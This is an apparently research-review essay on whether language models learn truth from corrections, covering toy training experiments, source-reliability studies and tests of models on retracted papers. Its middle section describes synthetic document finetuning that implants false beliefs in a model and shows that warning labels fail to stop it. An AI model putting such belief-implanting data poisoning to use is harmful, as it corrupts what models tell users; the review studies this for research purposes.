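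A better test keeps several wrong rules but lets the network learn to predict which one a wrong solution will follow. If right answers benefit because errors are unpredictable, this should remove the benefit. Krestnikov ran this learnable-selector control and measured a shift in the right answer's share.

The cause of the shift is uncertain. The corpora were not matched in other respects, and Krestnikov has not identified why the share fell below the neutral value. Krestnikov therefore offers compression as an interpretation of the result, not as its established cause. Krestnikov also ran a replication with larger networks, of 1.12 billion to 3.08 billion parameters, but these processed only 44% of their training text.

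### Frequency against consistency

Krestnikov also made wrong solutions more common than right ones. The table shows the results for random errors at 86 million parameters. It uses a less strict selection of problems than the main test, so the figure for equal numbers of right and wrong solutions is a little below 59.0%.

| Wrong solutions for each right one | Right solutions in the text | Probability of the right answer | Pairs in which the right answer wins |
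|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 56.3% | 88.7% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 44.9% | 79.4% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 36.1% | 76.3% |

The right answer always gets more probability than its frequency alone would give it. When errors are four times as common, it gets 36.1% instead of 20%. Wrong answers together still get most of the probability, although the right answer is the most likely single answer in many cases. The last column would suggest that the network strongly favors the truth.

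When the wrong rule is consistent, the network prefers the answer that most of the training solutions give. In Krestnikov's test of a 3.5-million-parameter network, it preferred the wrong answer in 72% of pairs when the wrong rule produced 60% of the solutions, and in 90% of pairs when it produced 80%. Each problem has only one wrong answer here, so the comparison can't be distorted by probability being split among several. The 72% and 90% are the share of pairs in which the network preferred the wrong answer, not the probability it gave that answer. A network that perfectly matched a 60:40 corpus would give every wrong answer a probability of 60% and therefore prefer it in every pair.

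Many real errors are more like the consistent rule than the random mistakes. Calculation slips vary from student to student, but authors who copy a figure from one another all write the same number. The 76 articles that repeated the unsupported estimate of lichen cover, for example, would all give a network the same answer. If the estimate is wrong, the articles contain no disagreement that could help the network detect the mistake. A wrong theory can also be consistent, with its own terms and worked examples.

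Real falsehoods, unlike Krestnikov's isolated rules, can conflict with related facts. If someone multiplies 10 by 5 and gets 40, the error will cause problems when they divide up the result, and a false claim about a drug may conflict with what chemists have written about the molecule. It is still unclear whether real text contains enough of these conflicts to put consistent errors at a disadvantage.

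*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study of real pretraining, gives some reason for caution. The researchers tested copies of the OLMo 3 models saved at many points during training. In the prompt, they first labelled some obvious claims as true or false, such as the false claim that the Renaissance began in Japan. They then asked about common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as the fact that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there. A model that goes by what sounds true will do badly on these.

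Accuracy rose and fell sharply from one saved copy of a model to another without steadily improving, while scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable. Wen and colleagues suggest that circuits that generalise compete for limited capacity with shallower ones learned earlier, and that the text in each stretch of training may determine which kind dominates. Their test requires no discovery, since many books give the length of Mercury's day. Yet after training on trillions of tokens, the models still did not reliably choose what is true over what only sounds true.

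### Errors with a check attached

Corrective text adds a right answer and also presents a claim alongside the evidence against it. Krestnikov tried several versions of this with the consistent wrong rule, and most failed.

In the simplest experiment, some solutions came with an observation. For example, a wrong solution predicts 40 items, and the next line reports that someone counted 50 and marks the mismatch with a cross. Krestnikov expected these failures to put the wrong rule at a disadvantage. But the network showed no preference for right answers on ordinary problems, even when half of the training problems included an observation. The wrong rule always falls short by *a*, so the mismatches were regular and the network could learn them as one more rule.

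Other corpora added corrections that moved from a wrong number to the right one. Some gave a different excuse for each failure, such as that 5 is prime, so the base must be added once more. Others always applied the same repair. After training on thousands of these passages, the networks had not learned to prefer right answers to ordinary problems. They favoured the right answer in 48.2% of pairs with the varied excuses and 49.7% with the fixed repair.

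A variant that Krestnikov calls chained verification came closest to working. Each solution ends with a calculation that checks it. For example, under the wrong rule 10 × 5 is 40, but dividing 40 by 5 gives 8, which is 2 short of the original 10. The discrepancy is zero in a right solution, but in a wrong one it varies with the details of the problem, so a network cannot learn it as a fixed pattern.

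| Parameters | Right solution preferred, with a check | Consistent wrong rule, no check |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 70.9% | 47.2% |
| 12 million | 64.2% | 49.6% |
| 86 million | 60.5% | 51.4% |

These figures are percentages of pairs, and Krestnikov did not measure the share of probability for this experiment. Krestnikov does not interpret the decline with size, partly because the gap between the two measures shrinks in larger networks, which could produce such a decline by itself. The largest size also has only two training runs.

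The first version reported the smallest network's results separately for each type of check. Undoing an arithmetic calculation step by step worked best, and the network preferred the right solution in 95.8% of pairs. With numerical checks of a derivative, it did so in only 53.4%. With predictions from a tangent line, it did so in 34.8%, so it usually preferred the wrong solution. A check helps only if right and wrong answers produce visibly different results, and the tangent-line approximation leaves a discrepancy even when the solution is right, which hides the effect of the wrong rule.

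But the preference seems to come from the words of the check itself. The score covers the whole solution, including the discrepancy at the end, and zero is easier to predict than an irregular number. A wrong solution can therefore score worse even if the network did not assign a low probability to the wrong answer itself. Two other results support this reading. When Krestnikov removed the check from the chained problems, the right solution scored better in only 44.3% of pairs. On the ordinary problems, it scored better in only 43.3% of pairs for networks trained with checks.

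When a fact-check describes its evidence before giving a rating, knowing the truth likewise helps a model mainly in predicting the evidence. In Krestnikov's experiment, learning to predict the outcome of a check did not lead the network to assign a lower probability to the same error where no check followed.

### The missing experiment

The crosses in the observation corpus come closest to verdicts, but they always agreed with the count. Finding out what verdicts teach would require several corpora that differ only in whether the verdicts follow the truth or something that merely correlates with it.

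Krestnikov's multiplication problems would be a good place to start. When the right rule and the consistent wrong rule are equally common, neither has an advantage, so any preference must come from the added text. Half of the worked solutions would give 10 × 5 as 50 and half as 40. Separate passages would provide evidence by reporting counts, such as someone emptying ten bags of five marbles and finding 50. Krestnikov's networks did not use such evidence without help, and the experiment would test whether verdicts teach a network to use it.

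The verdicts would come in a third kind of passage, which quotes a solution and ends with "right" or "wrong". Half of the quoted solutions would be wrong. A phrase such as "as every schoolchild knows" would appear with 80% of the wrong solutions and 20% of the right ones, as a surface cue. The corpora would differ only in the final word of these passages.

| What the verdicts follow | Wrong solutions called "wrong" | Right solutions called "wrong" | Saving from truth beyond the cue (bits) |
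|---|---|---|---|
| The truth, whatever the phrase | 74% | 26% | 0.113 |
| The phrase, whatever the truth | 74% | 26% | 0 |
| The opposite of the truth | 26% | 74% | 0.113 |
| A coin toss | 50% | 50% | 0 |

In the second corpus, the correctors mark as wrong 90% of the solutions that contain the phrase and 10% of the rest. The verdicts in the first two corpora are therefore equally accurate, but knowing whether a solution is correct helps predict the verdict only in the first.

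After training, the researcher would have each network continue an ordinary solution that contains no verdict, and measure the share of probability it gives the right answer. If verdicts teach a network to favour what is true, this share should be above 50% for both corpora. If they teach it only when to write "wrong", the share should stay at 50% for both, even if the network predicts the verdicts well.

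A rise on multiplication alone would be ambiguous, because the network might have learned only which of two rules the correctors prefer. The corpora should therefore also include another type of problem, such as the areas of tiled floors, with its own right rule, wrong rule and counts, but no verdicts. Its wrong rule should not resemble the one for multiplication. To favour the right areas, a network would need to have learned more generally to trust the answer that agrees with the counts.

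The third corpus, with reversed verdicts, tests whether a network can represent the truth without endorsing it. Knowing which solutions are right saves just as many bits there as in the first corpus, because the network can predict each verdict by reversing its own judgement. A probe might find an equally good truth signal in networks trained on either corpus, even though their ordinary answers moved in opposite directions. That would suggest that learning to predict verdicts produced a representation of truth, but that the correctors' verdicts determined how the network used it. If right answers gained more in the first corpus than wrong answers gained in the third, the difference would show how much the counts contributed.

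Each problem should have only one wrong answer, because splitting probability among several wrong answers could inflate the result. No source should be labeled as reliable, since the label would give the network another way to choose between the rules. The networks should have at least 86 million parameters, the smallest size at which Krestnikov found a dependable effect. Each condition needs several training runs, which is practical at such sizes, as Krestnikov documents more than 500 runs.

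Finetuning an existing model would be a poor substitute for training one from scratch, because the existing model has already learned that 10 × 5 is 50. It may also take a lot of text to override that. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that implanting a false fact typically took 2,000 to 10,000 synthetic documents, and more for the least plausible facts.

The researcher would also have to vary how often verdicts occur. If one passage in ten contained a verdict, the training pressure would be thousands of times stronger than in ordinary web text. Any rise in the right answer's share might disappear at realistic rates, so the researcher would have to repeat the test with progressively fewer verdicts. If the share did not rise even at one in ten, the rarity of corrections could not explain the result.

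## Whether denials and retractions change what a model believes

Without that experiment, the evidence has to come from studies in which researchers either finetuned existing models on false or conflicting statements or asked finished models about retracted papers.

A model can predict a denial without believing it. For example, it can learn to write "false" after the claim that beetroot juice cures snoring, and still recommend beetroot juice to someone who wants to stop snoring. Researchers therefore test what a model believes with questions and tasks that depend on the claim but don't ask the model to complete a fact-check.

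Training makes such a split likely. For example, a document might open with a one-line warning that its contents are false, then explain for 500 words why bakers heat their ovens to 450°F for cakes. Nearly all the loss comes from those 500 words, and a model lowers it by learning to expect "450". The loss on this document is the same whether the model learns to expect "450" only after such a warning or learns it as a fact about cakes. A model that learned the false temperature as a fact does worse only on other texts, such as an ordinary recipe that gives 350°F. The pressure to keep a false claim tied to its warning therefore comes from true statements elsewhere in the training text, and it is very weak if those are rare.

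### Implanting a false claim

*Believe It or Not* mainly uses synthetic document finetuning, which implants a belief by training a model further on machine-written documents that all presuppose some claim. For each claim, the researchers started from a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim was true. A language model then planned, wrote and revised various kinds of document from that world, such as news articles and textbooks. The researchers finetuned Meta's assistant model Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents, of about 500 tokens each, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

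They did this for 24 false claims of varying plausibility. Some were about events after the model's original training text ended, such as that Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025. Others misreported earlier events, such as that the golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022. "Subtle" claims were technical errors that sound reasonable, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. "Egregious" claims contradicted basic knowledge, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law instead of an inverse square law.

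After finetuning the model on the false cake temperature, for instance, the researchers asked it to write code for a smart oven and to estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment. For most of the implanted claims, the model answered such questions as if the claim were true. It usually still did so when it was told to disregard the finetuning and reason from first principles, and after four rounds of objections from another model.

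The researchers also trained a probe to distinguish true statements of general knowledge from false ones using the model's internal states. For most claims, it classified the implanted statement as true and the correct one as false. A stricter probe, which they trained on a smaller model to pick out implanted falsehoods, identified most of them. It missed every claim about events after the model's original training and three of the five about earlier events.

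Belief in egregious claims was much less robust. The model with the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but correctly identified it as false when the researchers asked what was wrong with a passage that stated it. The original model's expectations also mattered in general. The probability it assigned to the false option in a multiple-choice question accounted for roughly 60% of the variation between claims on most measures of success.

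### Documents that come with a warning

The researchers then put warnings at the top of the documents. The shortest warning described the text as a synthetic document inserted into training data to make models "believe something false". A longer version also summarized the false story and pointed out which parts were wrong. They also tried user-assistant chats and instructions to pretend.

| What the model trained on | Effect on belief in the implanted claim |
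|---|---|
| Documents with a short warning | Weaker for egregious claims, little or no change for the rest |
| Documents with a warning that identified the false parts | Weaker for egregious claims, little or no change for the rest |
| Chats with a warning | Weaker for egregious claims, no change for more plausible ones |
| Documents with an instruction to pretend | Prevented for egregious claims, only partly reduced for the rest |
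| Chats with an instruction to pretend | Prevented for all kinds of claim |

When the researchers showed the model the documents and asked whether they were trustworthy, it cited the warning and identified the contents as false. But during finetuning, it either did not apply this ability or absorbed the contents anyway. A more conspicuous warning, which described the text as a fake document from "Makebelievistan", also made no difference to the model's belief in the plausible claims.

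In the chats that did prevent belief, an opening instruction gave the false story, labelled it as false and told the assistant to act as if it were true. The researchers removed this instruction before testing, and the model answered truthfully. They think finetuning changed whatever part of the model handles role play and left its ordinary answers alone. A warning does not have this effect, because the model still has to predict a straightforward article or answer after it, with no character to attribute the claims to.

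Another, simpler reason may be that the instruction contained the whole false story, so the model could find the answers there instead of learning them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives "450" a probability of 0.01 without the instruction and 0.9 when the temperature appears a few lines earlier. Its loss on that number falls from 6.6 bits to 0.15 bits, which leaves very little for finetuning to teach. But this can't be the full explanation, because the longer warnings also summarised the story and the model still came to believe it. Telling the model to pretend without repeating the story would help show how much the role play itself contributes.

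These results apply more directly to some kinds of corrective text than to others. A retracted paper with a mark on its first page closely resembles the experiment's documents with warnings, because it has several thousand words supporting the claim and only a few withdrawing it. A fact-check is less like them, because it consists mostly of evidence against the claim, and none of the warnings in the experiment came with a sustained argument for the truth.

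In pretraining, a false statement about cakes would compete with recipes that give the right temperature. Finetuning also removes most of that competition. The 40,000 web pages in the experiment were a general sample, so few of them can have been about any particular claim. The warnings might work better in pretraining, at least when many other texts give the correct fact. For an obscure finding that appears only in one retracted paper and a few articles citing it, pretraining would offer no more protection than the finetuning did.

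### Who makes the claim

The researchers rewrote their documents to test whether a claim's source affects how strongly a model comes to believe it during training. The model believed the claims equally strongly whether the documents attributed everything to well-known people and institutions, attributed everything to believable fictional ones, or left out all names and affiliations. Replacing technical terms with everyday language lowered belief on some tests, but it also made the documents vaguer, so the cause is unclear. Belief depended more on whether the documents stated the claim directly and agreed with one another.

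This was surprising because *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024) had earlier suggested that models learn more from sources that have proved reliable. That study used meaningless strings of letters as sources, so that the model could not have learned anything about them in pretraining.

They finetuned Pythia, a base model with 2.8 billion parameters, in two stages. In the first, random strings served as aliases for famous people, and the training text included short definitions of the aliases, each beginning with one of two tags. If the tags were "vokfat" and "zurpel", one definition might be "vokfat xyz Cleopatra" and another "zurpel abc Socrates". The training text also included, as separate items, questions and answers about the aliases. The answers always fitted the definitions with the first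 tag, so xyz was a queen, but never those with the second, so abc might be someone who had lived in the United Kingdom. There were 1,000 aliases with each tag and five questions about each alias.

The second stage introduced new aliases and gave only their definitions, 320 with each tag. Nothing in this stage showed whether a definition was right. When the researchers then asked about the new aliases, the model's answers followed definitions with the reliable tag more often than definitions with the unreliable tag. The difference was small but held up over 20 repetitions with different random strings.

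The model's loss on the two kinds of definition was practically the same throughout. It learned to predict "Socrates" after "zurpel abc" as well as "Cleopatra" after "vokfat xyz", but it used one definition more than the other when answering questions. This is the clearest case in these studies of a model that predicts two statements equally well but believes them to different degrees. How well a model predicts corrections is therefore not enough to establish what it believes.

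The effect first became noticeable in models with about a billion parameters and grew with size. Krasheninnikov and colleagues expected this, because a model has to know that Socrates did not live in the United Kingdom to notice that a definition is wrong, and small models may lack such facts. They also found a weak effect in a tiny network trained from scratch on an artificial task with lists of numbers that required no outside knowledge, so knowledge may matter more than size itself.

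The researchers gave some of the new definitions a third tag that the model had never encountered. When they asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on these than on definitions with the reliable tag. This result has no good explanation. If the first stage had only taught the model to trust the reliable tag, the new tag should not have produced better answers. Perhaps the first stage mainly taught the model to discount the unreliable tag. That would explain why the model did better with the new tag than with the unreliable one, but not why it did better than with the reliable one. The questions in the first stage also covered only facts such as a person's occupation or century of birth, not names, so the model may have learned to use reliable definitions for those facts in particular. When the researchers combined both stages into one, the model did better with the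 reliable tag than with the new one.

### Trust in a source can override the evidence

In another version, each tag came with a mix of correct and wrong definitions. When the tags carried no information, the model relied on whether a definition fitted the questions and answers in its training text. But when the reliable tag was right 95% of the time, the model gave more weight to the tag than to this evidence. It absorbed the reliable tag's occasional wrong definitions, which the questions and answers contradicted, more than the correct definitions that came with the unreliable tag.

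A truth-tracking model would sometimes do this too, since a source that is right 95% of the time deserves some credit even when a few facts seem to contradict it. But here the model had five answers about each alias that did not fit the definition, so the result looks more like the contradiction pattern, in which the model relies on where a claim came from instead of assessing the claim itself.

The reason for the effect is uncertain. One proposal is that, after the first stage of training, the small parameter changes gradient descent makes to predict a reliable definition may also help the model answer questions about that alias. With the unreliable tag, the changes would help only with the definition. Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured the directions of these changes and found that those for definitions and those for questions agreed more under the reliable tag, but they don't know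 why.

When the model answered a question, a probe of its internal state could not identify which tag had come with the alias. This is evidence against a second proposal, that the model stores the two kinds of definition differently and retrieves only the reliable kind. The model probably does not retrieve a definition's source and use it to filter the definition when answering. If the source affects only how much the model learns during training, later evidence that the source was unreliable would not automatically weaken what the model has already learned.

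The tags might also have come to mean something like "is" and "is not". In a side experiment, the researchers used those words as the tags and skipped the first stage. When they asked for the name behind an alias, the model had absorbed "is" statements better than "is not" statements. They found no such difference when they asked about the person's attributes, such as the country where the person had lived. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing a plain denial, and the denial affected what the model would repeat more than what it would infer.

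### When documents disagree with each other

Neither study tested the common case in which two texts contradict each other and the model has to favour one. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, invented 1,000 people and wrote two conflicting biographies of each, with different birth dates, birthplaces, universities, fields of study and employers. One version might read like a newspaper and the other like a novel. They finetuned Llama 2 7B on both versions, then compared the probabilities it gave to short, neutral statements of the conflicting claims.

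The model favoured the newspaper's facts over the novel's in 63.9% of cases, and over those in the style of social media in 60.7%. It favoured facts from text with correct spelling over those from text with mistakes in 59.5%. It showed no preference between newspapers and scientific reports. The model still favoured the newspaper's facts when the researchers wrote the test statements in the style of a novel, so the preference was not simply for a familiar style in the test. In a series of Pythia models, the preference grew with model size.

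Li and colleagues suspected that the model had learned in pretraining which styles usually agree with other texts. To test this, they attributed some biographies to two groups of invented newspapers and varied how often added neutral biographies supported each group. The model had no preference when the support was equal, but when it was nine to one, the model came to favour the better-supported group, even for people for whom there was no supporting text. The same procedure could remove or reverse the model's preference for newspaper style over novels.

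Here the model learned to favour agreement with the majority of the training text. This is a good guide to truth if most texts are right, but it could work against people who correct popular mistakes, because someone who regularly contradicts most articles would look like an unreliable source. The few researchers who opposed the scientific myths in Letrud and Hernes's study would have looked less reliable than the many who repeated them. The model would be more likely to believe debunkers on subjects where many textbooks and other independent sources support them.

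The position of the source's name also mattered. The model formed similar internal states for newspapers in the same group when the name came at the start of each biography, but it did not separate the groups when the name came at the end. A language model reads from left to right, so a name at the end can't affect how it processes the sentences before it. The same limit applies to a fact-check whose rating comes last and, even more, to a retraction notice that the journal publishes on a separate page. A "retracted" label at the start of a title can more easily influence what the model learns from the paper.

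### Why sources mattered in some experiments and not in others

In the conflicting biographies, every gain for one version was a loss for the other, so even a slight preference showed in the results. The synthetic documents about cakes agreed with each other but conflicted with what the model had learned in pretraining, and a famous institution's name did little to outweigh that earlier learning.

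The amount of training differed too. In *Implicit meta-learning*, the model trained ten times on a single short definition of each new alias. In *Believe It or Not*, it trained on 40,000 documents about one claim. If a warning halves what a model learns from each document, 40,000 documents with warnings would have the effect of 20,000 without, still far more than the 2,000 to 10,000 that the method typically needs. Egregious claims need more documents, so any effect of the warnings would appear there first, and it appeared only there. The warnings may therefore have reduced learning for every claim, with so much repetition hiding the effect on the rest. Rerunning the experiment with 2,000 documents per claim would test this.

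The model with the random tags had also trained on thousands of questions whose answers showed that one tag was useful and the other was not. Llama had no comparable training to teach it that a document with a warning should count for less. It could interpret the warning when asked, but its finetuning never rewarded it for doing so. This suggests that corrections might work better if a model first trained on many warnings together with texts showing that the flagged claims are false. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested only artificial data, so it is still unclear whether ordinary web text provides enough of this training.

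If it does, a model could learn from corrections which publishers, styles and labels to discount. This would make its beliefs more accurate, including those about claims nobody has corrected. But the model would still be judging claims by their sources, so it would be misled by a true claim that resembles a hoax or a well-written paper that is wrong.

### Whether models recognise retracted papers

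Researchers can use retracted papers to test what models have learned from corrections in ordinary training text. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) chose 161 papers that journals had retracted before October 2023 and that had received exceptional attention in the news, on Wikipedia and on social media. This made it as likely as possible that the models' training text mentioned the retractions. He gave three open models, without web access, the title and abstract of each paper and asked whether it had been retracted and why.

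OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B recognised 29 of the retractions (18%), Google's Gemma 3 27B recognised 25 (16%) and DeepSeek R1 70B recognised 19 (12%). The models hardly ever claimed that an ordinary article had been retracted. When they saw only the titles and abstracts of more than 34,000 ordinary articles from eight journals, they made 28 false claims of retraction in about 49,000 usable answers (0.06%).

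The models clearly had some relevant information, since all three identified the same 14 retracted papers, where fewer than one would be expected by chance. But the ordinary articles made the test easier, because few of them can have been as famous or as contentious as the retracted ones. A model might answer "retracted" because its training text reported the retraction, or because the abstract describes the kind of sensational result that is often retracted. To tell these explanations apart, a study would need to include equally famous and surprising papers that have held up. The models rarely labelled ordinary papers as retracted, but that doesn't rule out guessing either. Retractions are uncommon, so a model that guessed sensibly from style and topic would also answer "no" for almost every ordinary paper.

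The reasons the models gave were often general and partly or completely wrong, so they don't settle whether the models had learned about the retractions. When a model named the journal, it often got the name wrong, and it nearly always got the volume number wrong. For a paper on superconductivity, Gemma gave fabricated data and results that others could not reproduce as the reasons. The retraction notice was actually about the origin of the materials, the account of the measurements and the processing of the data. Gemma's explanation would fit many retractions in physics. It could come from a model that had learned about the scandal but not its details, or from one that had learned nothing about it and described a typical case.

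Thelwall also checked whether the models might be recognising retracted papers by finding mistakes in them. He asked whether the ordinary articles contained clear errors of method, and all three models reported errors in most of them. Gemma did so in at least 97% of the articles from every journal for which it gave a usable answer. If the models had based their answers about retraction on such judgements, they would have wrongly labelled far more than a few dozen articles as retracted. They probably did not recognise retractions by assessing the research.

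A test using one author's retracted and unretracted papers comes closer to the missing comparison. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* reports that Konradin Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 references. Fifty were retracted papers by the anaesthesiologist Joachim Boldt, who has more retractions than anyone else, and fifty were papers of his that had not been retracted. The rest were by other researchers called J. Boldt. On average, the chatbots identified fewer than half of the retracted papers. They wrongly flagged almost 18% of Boldt's unretracted papers as retracted, but about 4.5% of those by his namesakes.

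The chatbots were thus about four times as likely to raise a false alarm when the paper was really Boldt's, as one would expect if they relied partly on his reputation. A reader who knew of his record might reasonably doubt his other papers too, but a guess based on reputation doesn't show which of his findings are correct.

### Knowledge that the question does not reach

A model may have stored more about retractions than these tests reveal. When the three open models answered "no", they often explained that the title and abstract contained no sign of a retraction. They seem to have answered by looking for a notice in the text they were given. Three of the supposedly intact articles turned out to have "RETRACTED" in their titles, and the models noticed it in eight of nine cases when they saw the full text.

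A model may also fail to recall a retraction when it is given only the paper's abstract. News reports on a retraction tend to be about the scandal and the people involved, and a model that has learned from them may not connect them with the paper's technical summary. In the experiments with aliases, the model similarly did very poorly when a definition gave the person's name first and the alias second, because the questions started from the alias. Other researchers have also found that a model trained on "A is B" often cannot answer a question that starts from B.

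The wording of the question also matters. When Metze's team retested seven of the chatbots three months later and also tried a shorter question, some answers changed from a plain yes or no to remarks such as "worth double-checking". Thelwall's percentages are therefore a lower limit on what the models have stored. They fairly measure what an ordinary user would get from a single question, but a better test of stored knowledge would try several questions, including some that begin with the authors' names or the events around the retraction.

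### Whether models still believe the retracted claims

A model that has never connected a paper with its retraction might still doubt the paper's claim if it has learned from other texts that the claim is doubtful. Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025), in *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, tested this more directly by asking GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, whether 61 claims from prominent retracted papers were true. They asked about each claim ten times, and left out papers that journals had withdrawn only for duplicate publication or ethical violations.

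About 66% of the answers called the claim true, partly true or consistent with research. Another 22% described it as unsupported or not established, and 11% as uncertain or disputed. Only seven of the 610 answers (1.1%) called a claim false. For 12 claims, the model said "true" all ten times. One of the 61 claims, that *Acinonyx kurteni* is the earliest known species of cheetah, is plainly wrong because the species was based on a single forged fossil. The journal retracted the paper in 2012.

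A retracted claim can still be true, so endorsing one is not always a mistake. The study also lacked a comparison with similar claims from papers that have not been retracted, so we can't tell how much the retractions, or the weaknesses that led to them, affected the model's answers. The effect would be considerable if the model endorsed 95% of the comparison claims, but zero if it endorsed 66%. The figures do show that the model had not learned to reject most claims whose supporting papers had been retracted.

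Under either of the rival answers, the model should have doubted these claims more than it did. If corrections had taught it to track truth, it should have rejected at least the claims that other evidence contradicts, and if they had taught it the contradiction pattern, it should have doubted the startling results that attract attention and then retraction. The simplest explanation is that corrections taught it little about these particular claims. Most later texts that cite a retracted paper don't mention the retraction, so the model may have read the claim many more times than the correction.

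Health was a partial exception. All ten of the model's answers expressed doubt for only five claims, and three of these concerned COVID-19 (ivermectin, face masks and vaccination). There are far more corrections on these subjects than on fossil cheetahs, so corrective text may have changed the model's answers here. But OpenAI also trains its assistants to be careful about public health, and that training alone could have produced the same answers. The study does not distinguish between these explanations.

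In another part of the study, Thelwall and colleagues asked the model to rate the quality of 217 papers, most of them retracted, 30 times each. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction, and 73% of the papers received an average grade between "internationally excellent" and "world leading". The researchers had also accidentally submitted two retraction notices in place of abstracts, and these received close to the lowest possible grade. As with the warnings on synthetic documents, the model responded to a notice in its prompt but showed no sign of applying anything it might have learned from such notices in training.

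Attempts to remove a claim from a model show how difficult it can be to change a belief by training against particular sentences. In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) wrote two sets of questions about 141 claims from 91 retracted papers. Before any removal, OLMo 3 7B's answers agreed with the papers on 88% of the first set and 85% of the second. These figures are high partly because the researchers kept only questions that this model could answer. The journals retracted the papers after 2024, perhaps too late for the training text to include the notices, so the figures cannot show that retractions failed to change the model's answers.

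The researchers then trained the model to stop giving the expected answers to the first set of questions, while preserving its answers on other subjects. Agreement on that set fell to 45%, but on the second set, which asked about the same claims in different ways, it was still 78%. The model had mostly learned not to give certain answers to certain questions. With Llama 3 8B, a different method reduced agreement from 85% to 33% on the first set and from 76% to 13% on the second, but it also lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test from 65% to 51%.

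## Disputes that were settled later

A model trained on today's web can answer questions about most old disputes from memory. It has to infer a dispute's outcome only when it reaches the first report of that outcome.

### Memorised and inferred verdicts

For most of the twentieth century, doctors blamed stomach ulcers on acid and stress. They later found that a bacterium causes many of them. Suppose 200 passages in the training text report this finding, scattered at random among trillions of tokens.

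When the model reaches the earliest of them in training, it has not yet been trained on text that gives the outcome. If its prediction follows old textbooks, it might give the right verdict a probability of 0.3, for a loss of 1.74 bits. If its prediction combines the evidence from biopsies and drug trials, it might give the right verdict a probability of 0.6, which lowers the loss by 1 bit to 0.74 bits.

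Gradient descent then shifts the parameters, which also makes the verdict easier to recall. After a few more passages, the model might give the verdict a probability of 0.99, and using the evidence could then barely reduce the loss. The training signal also weakens. For the right token's score, it is 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. As p rises from 0.3 to 0.99, the signal falls from 0.7 to 0.01, so it is about 70 times weaker for a memorised verdict than for one the model hasn't read.

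In single-pass training, the model goes through its text once, so it keeps encountering disputes whose outcomes it has not read. Memorizing the cause of ulcers does not help it predict the outcome of a dispute about asthma or the age of a rock. Learning to weigh evidence does help, as does learning how disputes usually end. The model can improve at both over thousands of disputes, so a good score on unread outcomes can be hard to interpret because either skill could have contributed to it.

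Famous disputes add little to the pressure on a model to infer verdicts from evidence, but a thousand obscure disputes, each settled in a single report, give it a thousand verdicts it hasn't already read. The order of the text also matters. If 200 passages give the verdict on ulcers and 20 describe evidence without giving it, and they appear in random order, there is a 200/220, or 91%, chance that a verdict comes first and the model reaches it without having read any of that evidence. With one verdict and three reports of evidence, the chance is only 25%. Training therefore rewards inference most in disputes that few people wrote about, although these also provide less evidence to infer from. An article that sets out its evidence before its conclusion avoids the problem of order, because the evidence is already in the model's input when it predicts the conclusion.

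### Stomach ulcers and *Helicobacter pylori*

Before 1982, textbooks taught that excess acid caused ulcers and that hardly anything could live in the acidic stomach. A few pathologists had described spiral bacteria there. In 1954, however, the American doctor Eddy Palmer examined biopsies from more than a thousand patients and found none. He had used a stain that shows these bacteria poorly. Drugs that reduced acid healed ulcers, though the ulcers often came back when patients stopped taking them.

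In 1982 Robin Warren and Barry Marshall grew the bacterium now called *Helicobacter pylori* from stomach biopsies in Perth, Australia. They reported in 1984 that almost all their ulcer patients carried it. Marshall then drank a culture of it and developed an inflamed stomach, but not an ulcer. Many specialists replied that the bacteria might just settle in tissue that something else had damaged. In a trial that Marshall and colleagues published in 1988, ulcers returned within a year in 84% of the patients who still had the bacteria and in 21% of those who no longer did. That difference is hard to explain if the bacteria played no part in causing ulcers.

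In 1994 a panel convened by the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for infected ulcer patients, and in 2005 Marshall and Warren won the Nobel Prize. Textbooks now say that the main causes of ulcers are the bacterium and painkillers such as aspirin and ibuprofen, and that most infected people never get an ulcer.

The table shows what a model would conclude at three dates, depending on what it goes by.

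| What the model goes by | Text up to 1980 | Text up to 1990 | Text up to today |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most frequent view | Acid and stress | Acid and stress | Bacteria |
| The most recent view | Acid and stress | Undecided | Bacteria |
| Explicit verdicts | Bacteria don't live in the stomach | Conflicting | Bacteria |
| The evidence | Acid, with relapses unexplained | Probably bacteria | Bacteria and certain painkillers |

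In 1980 the evidence did not yet favour bacteria as the cause of ulcers, so even a model that weighed it perfectly would have been wrong. Explicit verdicts would have misled a model most, because Palmer's search looked like a thorough test of the idea. By 1990 the four methods gave different answers. They give nearly the same answer today, so asking a current model what causes ulcers cannot show which method it uses.

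### Predicting results published after training

Researchers can avoid the problem by asking about results that came out after a model's training text ends. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) did this with BrainBench, a set of 200 abstracts published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023. Neuroscientists wrote a second version of each abstract that changed the result but still read coherently. The version that a model predicted better counted as its answer. Fifteen models averaged 81.4% accuracy, compared with 63.4% for 171 neuroscientists. The human score rose to 66.2% when only answers with self-rated expertise in the top fifth were counted.

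The models had probably not memorised the abstracts. They did no better on abstracts from early 2023 than on later ones, and a standard test for memorised passages found no sign of memorisation. They did much worse when they saw only the sentence containing the result, so they must have used the background and methods too.

But scientists write the background of an abstract after they know the result. Someone who has found that a drug impairs memory will probably begin with reasons to expect impairment. A model could choose the result that best fits the background, relying on scientists' habit of publishing results that fit the story. The neuroscientists saw the same backgrounds, so these hints alone don't explain why the models did better, although a model may be more sensitive to them.

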